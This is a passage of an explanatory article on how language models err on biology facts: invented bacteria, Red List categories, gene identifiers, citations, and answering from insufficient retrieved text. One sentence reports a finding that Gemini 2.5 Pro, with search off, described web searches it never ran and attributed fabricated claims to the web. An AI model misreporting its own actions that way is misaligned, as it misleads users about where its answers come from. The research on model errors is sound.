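Associated errors thus made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. They were also much harder to detect. Cheang and colleagues tested several methods that use a model's internal activity to tell wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on LLaMA for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. When trained to decline questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

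When a model has learned almost nothing about a species, its internal state tends to differ from its state during real recall, and developers can train it to decline to answer. The harder cases are probably names for which the model has many strong associations but lacks the particular fact. An obscure species in a famous genus may be one such case, because the first word of its name has many associations and the second has few. This is an extrapolation, since Cheang and colleagues did not test species names.

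### Two hundred invented bacteria

The largest test of false recognition in biology used bacteria that do not exist. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, gave 57 models 200 invented binomial names each and asked how much they knew about the species. The models had no access to web pages or databases. They could answer "Limited", "Moderate", "Extensive" or "NA", and the prompt told them to choose "NA" if the species was not real or they had no information about it. The names came in four categories of 50:

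| Category | Example | Real part |
|---|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field | None |
| Invented genus and epithet in Latin style | *Solispira lumina* | None |
| Real genus, invented epithet | *Mycobacterium ferrum* | Genus |
| Invented genus, real epithet | *Temporibacter coli* | Epithet |

The strict format of scientific names makes such inventions easy. Münch, Safaei and colleagues point out on their project website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, that even a newly coined name should look right at a glance.

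Of 11,399 responses, 66% were "NA", 33.6% claimed some knowledge of a species that does not exist, and 0.3% were technical failures. The rate of false recognition ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 92% for Meta's llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The overall figure is a poor guide to any particular model because it averages over large and small models released between 2023 and 2025, none of which is current.

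The error rate also measures how often models claimed to know about the bacteria, which they did not have to describe. The prompt partly explains the mildest claim, "Limited", because it defined that level by features such as fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. A nonexistent species meets both conditions, although the models should still have followed the instruction to answer "NA". If only "Moderate" and "Extensive" count as errors, the rates fall to between 0% and 0.5% for the leading models and to about 65% for the weakest.

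The wording of the prompt mattered most for weak models. Münch and colleagues compared three versions on a few models. Llama-3-8b-instruct claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species under the shortest prompt, which did not offer "NA" as an answer. The rate was still 97.5% under a longer prompt that offered "NA", and fell to 74% when the prompt also gave numerical criteria for each level. For larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rates were 1.5%, 0.5% and 0%. Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku, and its low rates here fit their account that the model declines by default.

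A name with a real genus might mislead models more often than a wholly invented one, because models have learned a great deal about a genus such as *Mycobacterium*. Münch and colleagues chart the four categories separately for each model, but do not discuss this comparison in their text. The overall rate does not settle the question either. The 100 names with one real part account for about 5,700 responses, more than the 3,835 false recognitions, so in principle every false recognition could have involved such a name.

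However, a real genus was not necessary for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3b-instruct, to invent an answer. It rejected only 16 of the 200 names. Even if all 16 were pairs of English words, it still claimed to know about at least 34 of the 50 "species" with names like Amber Field. A fairer test of the genus effect would pair the same invented epithet with a real genus and an invented one, then compare the answers.

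A model can be very good at rejecting invented names and still guess when it doesn't know a fact about a real subject. GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" for 97.5% of the invented bacteria, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 81%. The two tests differ in subject and format, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

### How well models judge their knowledge of real bacteria

Münch and colleagues also had 22 models rate their knowledge of 3,884 real species. All the models gave the same rating for only 91 species, and for 456 the ratings ranged from "NA" to "Extensive". The small model gpt-4o-mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings also tracked the number of Google results for each species more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.36 for gpt-4o-mini. Caution has a drawback, however, as GPT-4 and gpt-5-nano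 answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as other models did.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from the species names. Münch and colleagues point to recently renamed species such as *Metamycoplasma arthritidis*, variant spellings such as *terra* and *terrae*, and the prefix "pseudo-", as in *Rhodopseudomonas pseudopalustris*.

Münch and colleagues then tested 31 models on ten bacterial traits. For each trait, the models had to choose from a fixed list of answers and could not decline. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight. A model that always answers "no" to a yes-or-no question therefore scores 50%, even if "no" is nearly always right. Average balanced accuracy was 89.8% for whether a species forms spores but only 53.0% for whether it forms biofilms, the layers in which many bacteria grow on surfaces. Ancestry probably explains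 much of this difference. Spore formation tends to run through whole groups of related bacteria, so the genus name is often enough to predict it. Biofilm formation, however, can vary between strains of one species.

The models' ratings of their own knowledge were only modestly informative. Balanced accuracy averaged 72.6% for species they rated "Limited", 76.2% for "Moderate" and 79.7% for "Extensive". The value of the ratings varied by trait. When Münch and colleagues chose the best model for each trait and kept only the species it rated "Extensive", accuracy rose from 69.5% to 98.1% for Gram staining, a standard way of dividing bacteria into two groups, and from 79.4% to 90.9% for whether a species causes disease in plants. It hardly changed for motility and fell by seven points for tolerance of extreme environments. Some of the gain for Gram staining may come from leaving out some of the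 few species that stain both ways, because models do badly on these species and they weigh heavily in balanced accuracy.

Münch and colleagues used models to assign traits that were missing from the reference data, then checked a sample of the assignments with the help of an AI system that searched the literature. Where the model had given its knowledge the highest rating, "Extensive", and the search gave a clear result, published research supported 21 of 26 assignments. The contradictions were mostly about cell shape and similar features, where, according to Münch and colleagues, models can generalize too far from the genus.

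### A trait borrowed from dangerous relatives

The study also documents a case of such a generalization. Laboratories handle bacteria at different biosafety levels, with stricter containment at higher levels. *Brucella* is best known for species that cause brucellosis and require level 3, but *Brucella cytisi* belongs to level 1, the lowest. Taxonomists recently moved it from *Ochrobactrum* to *Brucella*, and some reject the move.

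Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed *B. cytisi* at level 3. The model had only the name to go on, and the likely route to the error is short:

1. The word *Brucella* appears in a great deal of text about dangerous pathogens and strict containment.
2. The epithet *cytisi* appears in much less text, and some of what exists uses the old name, *Ochrobactrum cytisi*.
3. The prompt required a biosafety level, so the model could not decline.
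4. The associations of the genus outweighed the little that the model had learned about the species.

Münch and colleagues similarly suggest that the model overestimated the risk because the species is genetically close to pathogenic *Brucella*. But the model had no genetic data, so any information about that closeness must have come from text and names. Asking the model about the same bacterium under its old name would test this. If the answer dropped to level 1, the genus name would be the most likely cause.

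The model made the same mistake with *Brucella grignonensis*, but it was still the most accurate of all the models on biosafety levels. Its balanced accuracy was 91%, and it correctly identified all eight level-3 species in the data. Inferring from related species probably helped, because closely related bacteria often need similar precautions. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, a 2026 review, lists transferring observations from one organism to another as an error that researchers should check for.

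A search engine that turned this answer into prose might write that *Brucella cytisi* "requires biosafety level 3 containment". The species and the safety standard are both real, and the claim is true of the bacterium's best-known relatives, but a laboratory that believed it would take needless precautions. If the search engine instead described a dangerous species as harmless because its relatives are, it would put laboratory staff at risk.

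## The errors that arise in biology

The false claim about *Brucella cytisi* was that it has a trait found in its well-known relatives, which it lacks. Other false claims in biology state the wrong country for a species, the wrong number for a gene or the wrong finding for a paper. Researchers have counted some of these errors by checking answers against databases, but there are only scattered examples of others.

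### Ranges, conservation status and threats

Models can easily give a species the wrong range. Few pages say where a species does not live, and biologists keep much of what they know about ranges in maps and specimen databases rather than in sentences. Country names are also so familiar that almost any of them sounds plausible. Mexico, for example, sounds plausible for the moth *Hylesia nigricans*. Models can also give an outdated conservation status, because a species that was Vulnerable in one assessment may be Endangered in the next, and pages with the old status stay online. When models guess at threats, they may name farming or climate change, which affect so many species that they sound right for nearly all of them.

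Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, tested five models on all three subjects. The Red List, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains, sorts species by risk of extinction. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and two that anyone can download, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Uryu ran them in August 2025 with web search off, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. The test covered 21,955 species assessed in 2022 and 2023, of which about 48% were vertebrates, 45% plants, 6% invertebrates and 1% fungi.

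| Task | What the model had to do | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Pick the species' lineage, from kingdom to family, from several choices | 94.9% | GPT-4.1, 98.2% |
| Threats | Name the threats to the species, from 12 broad categories | 46.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 47.5% |
| Distribution | List every country where the species lives | 45.6% | GPT-4.1, 53.4% |
| Red List category | Give the category, such as Endangered | 27.2% | GPT-4.1, 42.8% |

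All the scores except the last include partial credit. In the classification task, accuracy was 98.0% when the wrong choices were random and 91.8% when they were close relatives of the right answer.

The result for Red List categories is weaker than Uryu suggests. Always giving the most common category would score 32.2%. GPT-4.1 beat that figure, but the average of the five models did not, although Uryu writes that the models beat this baseline and two other simple ones. Accuracy ranged from 9% for Near Threatened species to 49.1% for Data Deficient species, about which too little is known to judge the extinction risk. In 2,862 answers, a model called an Endangered species Vulnerable, which is one category less severe.

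Some of the failures may have been "null" answers, which the prompt told models to give if they could not determine the category. Uryu does not report how many there were. An accuracy of 27.2% on 109,755 answers means that almost 80,000 were not correct, but Uryu also says that those 2,862 answers made up 21.2% of all misclassifications, which implies only about 13,500 misclassifications. If "null" answers account for most of the difference, the models declined to choose a category far more often than they gave a wrong one. The difference could also be due to a calculation error.

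The prompts for countries and threats offered no such way out. For countries, Uryu reports a precision of 23.4% and a recall of 20.5%:

precision = correct countries named / all countries named

recall = correct countries named / all countries where the species lives

A precision of 23.4% means that about 77% of the countries named were wrong. Uryu concludes that models exaggerate ranges, but this does not follow from precision alone, because a list can be mostly wrong without being too long. If a species lives in ten countries and a model names eight, two of them correctly, its precision is 25% and its recall is 20%. Both values are close to Uryu's averages, yet the model has named too few countries.

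The precision figure may be too low, and the 45.6% that the models scored with partial credit is probably a better guide. Uryu also reports the Jaccard index, which divides the number of countries that two lists share by the number that appear on either, so identical lists score 100% and lists with nothing in common score zero. The models' lists matched the Red List exactly in 20.4% of cases, and the average Jaccard index was also 20.4%. The exact matches therefore account for the whole average, so the other lists must have shared practically no countries with the Red List. That is hard to believe for thousands of widespread species, and it conflicts with the 45.6%. The scoring program may have treated each list as a single item, so that one missing country made the whole list wrong.

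The figures for threats conflict too. Uryu reports that 90.3% of answers contained at least one correct threat, but that average precision was only 4.2%. Both figures cannot be right, because there are only 12 categories, and an answer with one correct threat has a precision of at least 8.3% even if it names all 12. The average of 1.7 false threats per species is easier to reconcile with the other results. It means that a typical answer combined one or more threats from the Red List with one or two that the list does not give for that species. Some of the unlisted threats could be real ones that the assessors did not record.

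Uryu's comparison of groups is probably more reliable, because every group was scored the same way. In classification, models were 95.6% accurate for vertebrates and 89.1% for invertebrates. The differences were larger when models had to supply the answer themselves. On distribution, they scored 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi, and on Red List categories, 35% for vertebrates and 19.3% for plants. These gaps fit the weakness on rare subjects, because people have written much more about vertebrates than about fungi.

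The amount of text about a group of animals only partly explains how well models answer questions about it. Models scored higher on Red List categories for mammals (50.8%) than for amphibians (33.5%), but lower on ranges (51% for mammals and 59.2% for amphibians). Uryu suggests that amphibians' small, well-defined ranges are easier to learn. If a species lives in one country, the model also has only one to name, whereas a widespread mammal lives in many countries and the model can miss any of them.

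Dorm, Millard and colleagues had earlier found a similar order of difficulty in *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were about 20 percentage points more accurate than simple baselines at judging whether a species occurs in a given place, but only about 10 points better than random guessing at classifying threats. The models also did poorly at producing whole range maps. The study's published code, *eco-llm*, shows that the team tested knowledge of traits on birds and mammals, two of the best-documented groups.

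Comparable tests of models released in 2026 do not seem to exist. Current models would probably score higher because they answer difficult factual questions much more accurately than earlier ones, but nobody appears to have measured whether the gap in accuracy between vertebrates and fungi has narrowed.

### Missing facts or poor reasoning

Uryu interprets the results as a gap between knowledge and reasoning, with models good at retrieving stable facts, such as a species' family, but bad at weighing evidence and applying numerical thresholds. Red List categories do depend on thresholds. Under one criterion, for example, a population decline of at least 50% over ten years or three generations can qualify a species as Endangered, and a decline of at least 80% as Critically Endangered. Uryu attributes the 67.7-point difference between classification and Red List categories to "a fundamental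 architectural limitation", noting that it appeared in all five models and persisted even though the prompts for the harder tasks included examples.

The main problem with this interpretation is that the models had no evidence to weigh. They received a species' name, without any population counts or rates of decline, and had to give its category. To apply a threshold, a model would have had to recall those numbers for an obscure plant or fish. Recalling the category itself, which the Red List publishes, would be easier. The task therefore mostly tested memory, as the distribution task did.

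Classifying a species requires little knowledge of it. The first word of a binomial name is the genus, and every species in a genus belongs to the same family. A model that has learned that oaks, *Quercus*, belong to the beech family can classify an oak that wasn't in its training data, and could even classify an invented one. A species' Red List category can't be worked out from its name in this way. The classification task also included the right answer among the choices, which makes the difference between the scores even harder to interpret.

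Confusion between neighboring categories is also consistent with poor recall. A model may have learned that a species is threatened but not how severely, or it may have learned a category that predates the latest assessment. GPT-4.1 scored 42.8%, well above the average of 27.2%. Since all five models share the same basic design, this gap also suggests that training matters.

Models do much better when they are given text that contains the facts. In *Large language models overcome the challenges of unstructured text data in ecology*, Castro, Pinto and colleagues gave GPT-4 news reports about an invasive hornet and an invasive mosquito. When a report recorded a sighting, GPT-4 named the region correctly every time. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* reports over 90% accuracy in extracting data on Philippine vertebrates from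 text, although results were very poor for some groups. These tasks are easier than a Red List assessment, but they show that models can handle statements about ranges when the text supplies the information.

In *Testing the reliability of an AI-based large language model*, Gougherty and Clipp (2024) found that a model extracted categories and other discrete facts from ecological papers with over 90% accuracy but did badly on some quantities. Trouble with numbers could therefore contribute to the errors in Red List categories. To test this, researchers could give models the population data and criteria for each species and see whether they choose the right category. Uryu did not do this, and did not include models specialized in reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3.

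The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) repeats the interpretation anyway, presenting "fundamental architectural limitations" in applying Red List thresholds as demonstrated by research. On the available evidence, poor recall of rare facts is a simpler explanation for most of Uryu's results.

### Relatives, species and strains

Evolution makes related organisms similar, but it also produces exceptions, and an organism's name does not show which of its traits are exceptions. Inferring traits from a name can therefore give the right classification for an unfamiliar oak and the wrong biosafety level for *Brucella cytisi*.

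Sources also often describe a fact at a higher rank than the question requires. A page may say that a caterpillar eats oak leaves when the user wants to know which oak. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, measured how common this is with Global Biotic Interactions (GloBI), a database of which species eat, infest or pollinate which others. They checked 23,694 interactions against the Wikipedia article on one of the two species:

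| What the article contains | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| The name of the other species | 3.9% |
| Only a broader group, such as its genus | 7.1% |
| Neither | 89.1% |

The study left out articles of fewer than 3,000 characters, so the shares would probably be even lower for less documented species. It also found that models often choose a specific answer when a page gives only the broader group.

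Models that work with photographs have similar trouble with fine distinctions. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models that anyone can download to identify organisms at different ranks. Accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum, a very broad group such as the arthropods, to 12% for the scientific name. Larger models improved mainly at the broad ranks. Even BioCLIP-2, which was built to identify organisms, got only 54% of the scientific names right. A chatbot asked about a photographed moth could therefore misidentify it and give facts that are true of a different species.

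The same confusion can happen within a species, especially among bacteria. Most strains of *Escherichia coli* are harmless, but some cause severe illness. Bacteria can also pass genes to each other on plasmids, small loops of DNA, so two strains of one species may differ in whether an antibiotic kills them. A statement such as "this species is resistant to penicillin" may therefore be true only of the strain in one study.

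An AI answer goes beyond its evidence if it says a bacterium is resistant to a drug only because it carries a resistance gene, even if the answer names the correct strain. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* explains that whether the gene protects the bacterium depends on factors such as the gene's exact version, activity and location in the genome, and that laboratories confirm resistance by exposing the bacterium to the drug. The review warns about this error but does not measure how often models make it.

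### One name for several species, several names for one

No international code governs common names, so people in different places can use the same name for different animals, as with *gusano quemador*. Different species can also have similar names, such as the Asian hornet, *Vespa velutina*, and the Asian giant hornet, *Vespa mandarinia*. Castro and colleagues thought these two were easy to confuse, so they warned the models about the names in their instructions. Their good results therefore do not show how a search engine would handle a question about "Asian hornets" without such a warning.

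Databases do not fully solve this problem. The photograph test used common names from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a large collection of species records, but some of these names were Swedish, Danish or Norwegian. They had to be translated before scoring, because otherwise a model that gave the correct English name would have been marked wrong.

Scientific names are more precise, but they change. *Exploring a Large Language Model for Transforming Taxonomic Data into OWL* (2025) gives two common reasons. Taxonomists may discover that a species already had a valid name, or they may move it to a different genus because of new evidence about its ancestry. The cougar, for example, was once *Felis concolor* and is now *Puma concolor*. The team that tested the image models accepted either name as correct. Higher groups change too. In 2022, GBIF changed Squamata (lizards and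 snakes) from an order to a class and left their order blank.

An old species name can cause several kinds of error, even though it is not itself a false claim. A search for the new name may miss most of what people have written about the species, or a model may treat the two names as two species. When taxonomists split one species into two, older pages still describe both under one name, so an answer may give one species the range or diet of the other. A reader who follows the link will find support for the claim, because the page was correct when its author wrote it. There are no good counts of how often search answers make these mistakes.

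### Gene functions and identifiers

Many databases identify genes by arbitrary numbers. Ensembl, a widely used genome database, gives each human gene a code made up of ENSG followed by 11 digits. The format is easy to learn, but the digits follow no pattern.

Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, tested the free versions of six chatbots in January 2025. When Forero gave them the short names, or symbols, of 100 human genes and asked for the Ensembl codes, only 5% of the answers were correct. Most of the wrong codes belonged to other genes. Some examples:

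| Gene | Chatbot | Code it gave | What the code refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ACAT1* | Gemini | ENSG00000138668 | Another gene, *HNRNPD* |
| *ZNF267* | Grok | ENSG00000169194 | Another gene, *IL13* |
| *ANKS6* | ChatGPT | ENSG00000108779 | Nothing |
| *Adamts17* (mouse) | DeepSeek | ENSMUSG00000031977 | An entry that Ensembl has retired |

The code for *IL13* is especially misleading because it leads to a page about a real gene. A researcher who pasted it into an analysis might not get the error message that a nonexistent code would produce.

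The chatbots did far better at other tasks, and all six wrote working code for drawing a volcano plot, a standard chart of gene activity. Programming follows patterns, unlike Ensembl's numbers, but chatbots can also fail at tasks that follow patterns. Claude said that a change in DNA from TCC to TAC replaces the amino acid proline with glutamine, when it replaces serine with tyrosine. The genetic code is a short, fixed table that appears in biology textbooks, so the rarity of the information cannot explain this error.

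Forero's study was exploratory. It used small samples for most tasks, and the models it tested are now almost two years old. It also counts a "Not found" from Llama as a confabulation, although the chatbot made nothing up. The low score for identifiers is still striking because it covers all six chatbots.

Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*. They gave three OpenAI models 70 sets of human genes and asked what the genes in each set had in common. They examined every term from GPT-3.5 that did not match the genes' official descriptions in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, and found that none was truly invented. Some terms were obsolete, and others were close to the official description. For example, one answer included glucose transport when a gene in the set transports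 glucose-6-phosphate, a related molecule.

This result is compatible with Forero's. Joachimiak and colleagues accepted a term if it reasonably described any gene in the set, so a model had many ways to be right. Human genes are also among the best documented. The researchers deliberately did not ask for identifiers, because they and others had found that GPT models often invent them. But when the task called for exact numbers, the models invented those too. They reported p-values, which are supposed to measure how easily chance could explain a result, without running a statistical test. In some cases nobody had asked for p-values.

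The answers were also incomplete and unstable. For a set of genes linked to a disorder of balance and coordination, none of the methods that Joachimiak and colleagues tried with GPT-3.5 found "Schwann cell differentiation", one of the top results of a standard analysis. Changing three hash marks in the prompt to three equals signs produced very different lists of terms. A reader who saw only one of these lists would find it plausible and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

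In another experiment, the team replaced each gene's description with that of an unrelated gene. The model summarized the false descriptions instead of using what it could have recalled from the gene symbols. Supplied text can therefore override what a model learned in training, making its answer more or less accurate depending on whether the text is correct.

AI models make more errors when they write prose about genes than when they list terms. For *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write short essays about 20 sets of genes, and four scientists checked 403 sentences. They could verify every fact in 354 of them, or 88%. In another 34, GPT-4 speculated about what a gene might do, and in 15 it gave a gene the wrong function. For example, it wrote that WDTC1 helps regulate cell division and cell death, but WDTC1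 actually helps mark other proteins for processing and plays a role in forming fat tissue.

The gene's name may have contributed to this error. The letters WD refer to a structure found in many proteins, including some that do control cell division. Genes belong to families whose members resemble one another but often have different functions. Many genes also have different functions in different tissues, so a statement that is true of a gene in the liver can be misleading about the same gene in the brain.

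### Findings credited to real papers and authors

Hu and colleagues also built a second GPT-4 system to find papers that supported the essays. It attached 489 citations to the 403 sentences. The cited paper's title or abstract clearly supported the sentence for 383 citations, but not for the other 106 (22%). Some of those 106 may have contained support elsewhere in the paper, since the reviewers did not systematically read the full papers, so 106 is an upper limit on the number of citations that failed to support their sentences. Because the system was designed to find citations, this result is weak evidence of how accurately a model would cite from memory.

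A false claim with a real citation is harder to notice than an invented paper, because the link works and the title looks relevant. There are many opportunities for this error in biology, where thousands of papers have titles that combine a gene or species with a disease or region. Many specialists spend a career on one group of organisms, and formal species names often include the name of the person who first described the species, as in *Vespa velutina* Lepeletier, 1836. A model could therefore learn to strongly associate a person with a species without learning what the person found, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku linked Andrej Karpathy to a famous paper that he did not write.

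The review of microbial genomics lists wholly invented references among the risks, along with incorrect PMIDs, the numbers that the PubMed database assigns to medical and biological papers. A PMID is as arbitrary as an Ensembl code and usually appears in far fewer places than the paper's title, so a model may cite a real paper correctly but add the PMID of another. The review does not estimate how common any of these errors are, and good counts for biology papers are hard to find.

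### A comparison with medicine

Most of these causes also occur in other fields. Medicine, too, has broad and narrow categories, and Rayeed, Stewart and Ma used medical questions in their main experiment on incomplete sources. For example, they asked models which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The correct answer was "familial hyperlipidemia", an inherited form of high blood fats, but the page given to the models mentioned only "hyperlipidemia", the general condition. Models could choose one of five diseases or say they didn't have enough information.

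One of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, declined to answer 84% of the questions when the page mentioned neither the disease nor its broader category. When the page mentioned the category, it declined only 55%. Wrong answers rose from 2.5% to 18%, but correct answers also rose, from 14% to 27%, so the category helped in some cases. To test whether the category caused the change, the researchers edited pages that contained the exact disease. Models declined 17.4 percentage points less often when the edit replaced the disease with its category than when it deleted the sentence. Instructing the models to decline if the page gave only a category did not solve the problem.

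The researchers found the same effect with 900 questions about species interactions. However, the effect may be weaker in ordinary search answers. When models had to write an answer without a list of choices, none named the exact disease from a page that gave only the category.

Biology differs from medicine mainly in that the exact fact is missing more often. Wikipedia articles on drugs named the exact disease for 15% of the drug–disease facts that the researchers checked, while articles on species contained the exact answer for 3.9% of the species interactions. When an article gave any information about the answer, it gave only the broader category in about 39% of cases for drugs and 65% for species. A model that answers questions about species from these articles will therefore more often have a page that is accurate and relevant but too general to answer the question.

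## When the search step finds nothing, the wrong page or fiction

If a Wikipedia article gives only the genus of a caterpillar's food plant, a model may guess the species. The search step can also find nothing useful, miss the page that has the answer, or return fiction. Some questions have no answer because they assume something false.

### Missing facts and missed pages

Biology has many data voids, searches for which few or no reliable pages exist. If nobody has found a moth's caterpillar, no page can name its food plant. The search engine usually returns something anyway, because there are nearly always pages about the genus, a related species or a similar name. The model therefore rarely gets an empty list, which would make the void obvious.

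Sometimes the system does not seem to search at all. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 2,848 answers, 252 cited no source, and the share was highest for health, at 11.6%. These answers probably came from what the model learned in training. A model's output may also describe a search that never happened. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search off and found such descriptions in about 40% of one part of the test. Most of the claims attributed to the web in the model's wrong answers were fabricated.

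In other cases the answer exists but the search misses it. A paper may use a species' old name, or give the food plant only in a supplementary table. If the paper is behind a paywall, the search engine may have only the abstract, which usually gives the main finding but not the list of localities. Website owners can also block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites do this more often than sites that spread misinformation. There seems to be no similar count for scientific journals or museums.

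A single search can also miss an answer that is spread over two pages. For example, one page may give a moth's former name and another, under that name, its food plant. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a question about the server used in a company project. The project's documents give only the server's ID, so the system has to search again with that ID. Rashtchian and Juan describe a Google product for companies that search their own documents. Its checker reads the retrieved extracts and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and sends the system back to look for it. The product correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions, most of which needed several steps, although it first had to pick the right collection of documents out of four.

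Searching again can't help if nobody has recorded the fact, and it has a drawback even when someone has. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) found in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that giving a model more text also gives it more irrelevant text, which makes its answers worse.

### Relevant pages that lack the answer

A page can be highly relevant to a question without answering it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Text that contradicts itself is insufficient unless it gives a way to resolve the contradiction.

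Two members of the team give another example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025). The question is which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A page that explains what the error means is relevant, but it is insufficient unless it also says that the room was at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The story about the room is a popular myth, but the example still fits the definition, which does not require the text to be true. Joren and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the definition because a search engine has no correct answer to check against while it is running. A page that gives the wrong food plant for a moth therefore counts as sufficient context.

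To apply the definition to many questions, Joren and colleagues used a language model as a judge. The model lists the smaller questions that need settling, including any assumptions in the original question, then answers each from the text and gives a verdict. They tested several judges on 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had labeled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the text contained the correct answer.

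The next table shows how five models did on the same 115 pairs.

| Model | Insufficient text: correct | Insufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
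| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

Every model declined to answer at least half of the questions with insufficient text. When they did answer, four of the five were wrong more than 70% of the time, and GPT-4o was wrong 40% of the time. Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient text, so a single answer changes these rates by about two percentage points.

The models did better on three larger sets of questions. According to the study's summary, the leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient. In many of these cases the model could answer without the text. In others the question was yes-or-no, or the model could fill a small gap in the text. Many of the questions concerned films, bands and other subjects with long Wikipedia articles. Models have less training data on an obscure beetle, so the smaller set may be a better guide for such subjects.

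### Whether inadequate text causes wrong answers

Joren and colleagues found that models decline fewer questions when they receive retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

These figures are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and a model without web access should be cautious about answering those. The retrieved text was sufficient to answer 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, so the model should have given most of the additional answers.

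In a more telling comparison from the 2025 article by Rashtchian and Juan, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without any text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The first figure covers a whole set of questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient text, which may be harder. But those questions made up at least 22.6% of each set, so even if all of Gemma's errors without text had been on them, its error rate on them would have been at most about 45%. The insufficient text therefore probably led Gemma to give wrong answers that it would otherwise have withheld.

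Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the topic makes a model more confident, but they did not test this. The best evidence that the text itself is responsible comes from Rayeed, Stewart and Ma's experiment with edited pages, in which a broader category made models less likely to decline to answer. A page about a moth's genus may have this effect because it supplies terms such as "oak" and "leaf-feeding", which make a specific answer easy to write.

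### Deciding when to answer

The simplest remedy would be to decline whenever the judge finds the text insufficient, but the system would then lose all the correct answers that models give from insufficient text. Joren and colleagues instead combine the judge's verdict with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct:

predicted risk of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency))

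Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to earlier answers. The system declines to answer when the risk is above a chosen limit. A lower limit means fewer answers, but a larger share of them should be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it declines the 30 riskiest, 10 of which it would have got right, it gives 50 correct answers out of 70, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 71%.

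Adding the verdict to the model's confidence raised Gemma's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on one set of questions, when it answered only those it was surest of. The gain was over 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma showed no gain on a harder set, where it answered only 18.4% correctly overall. Questions about obscure species may be more like the harder set.

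Training a model to decline worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained the small model Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, and in 400 where the text was insufficient to answer the question, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On one set of questions, the share the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. This may be because most of the training examples still taught it to give a definite answer.

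Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) had better results with a different kind of training in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They argue that whether a text is sufficient depends on the model as well as the text, because one model may know the missing fact and another may not. They gave a model the same question with different pieces of evidence, sampled several answers each time and counted how many were correct. They then trained the model so that its probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more information" matched that success rate. If a model answers correctly in 3 of 10 attempts given only a patient's history, its probability of choosing to answer should be about 30%. On medical cases and questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, the method cut the Brier score, a standard measure of error in stated probabilities, by up to 60%. It also led to fewer wrong answers than the alternatives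 they tried.

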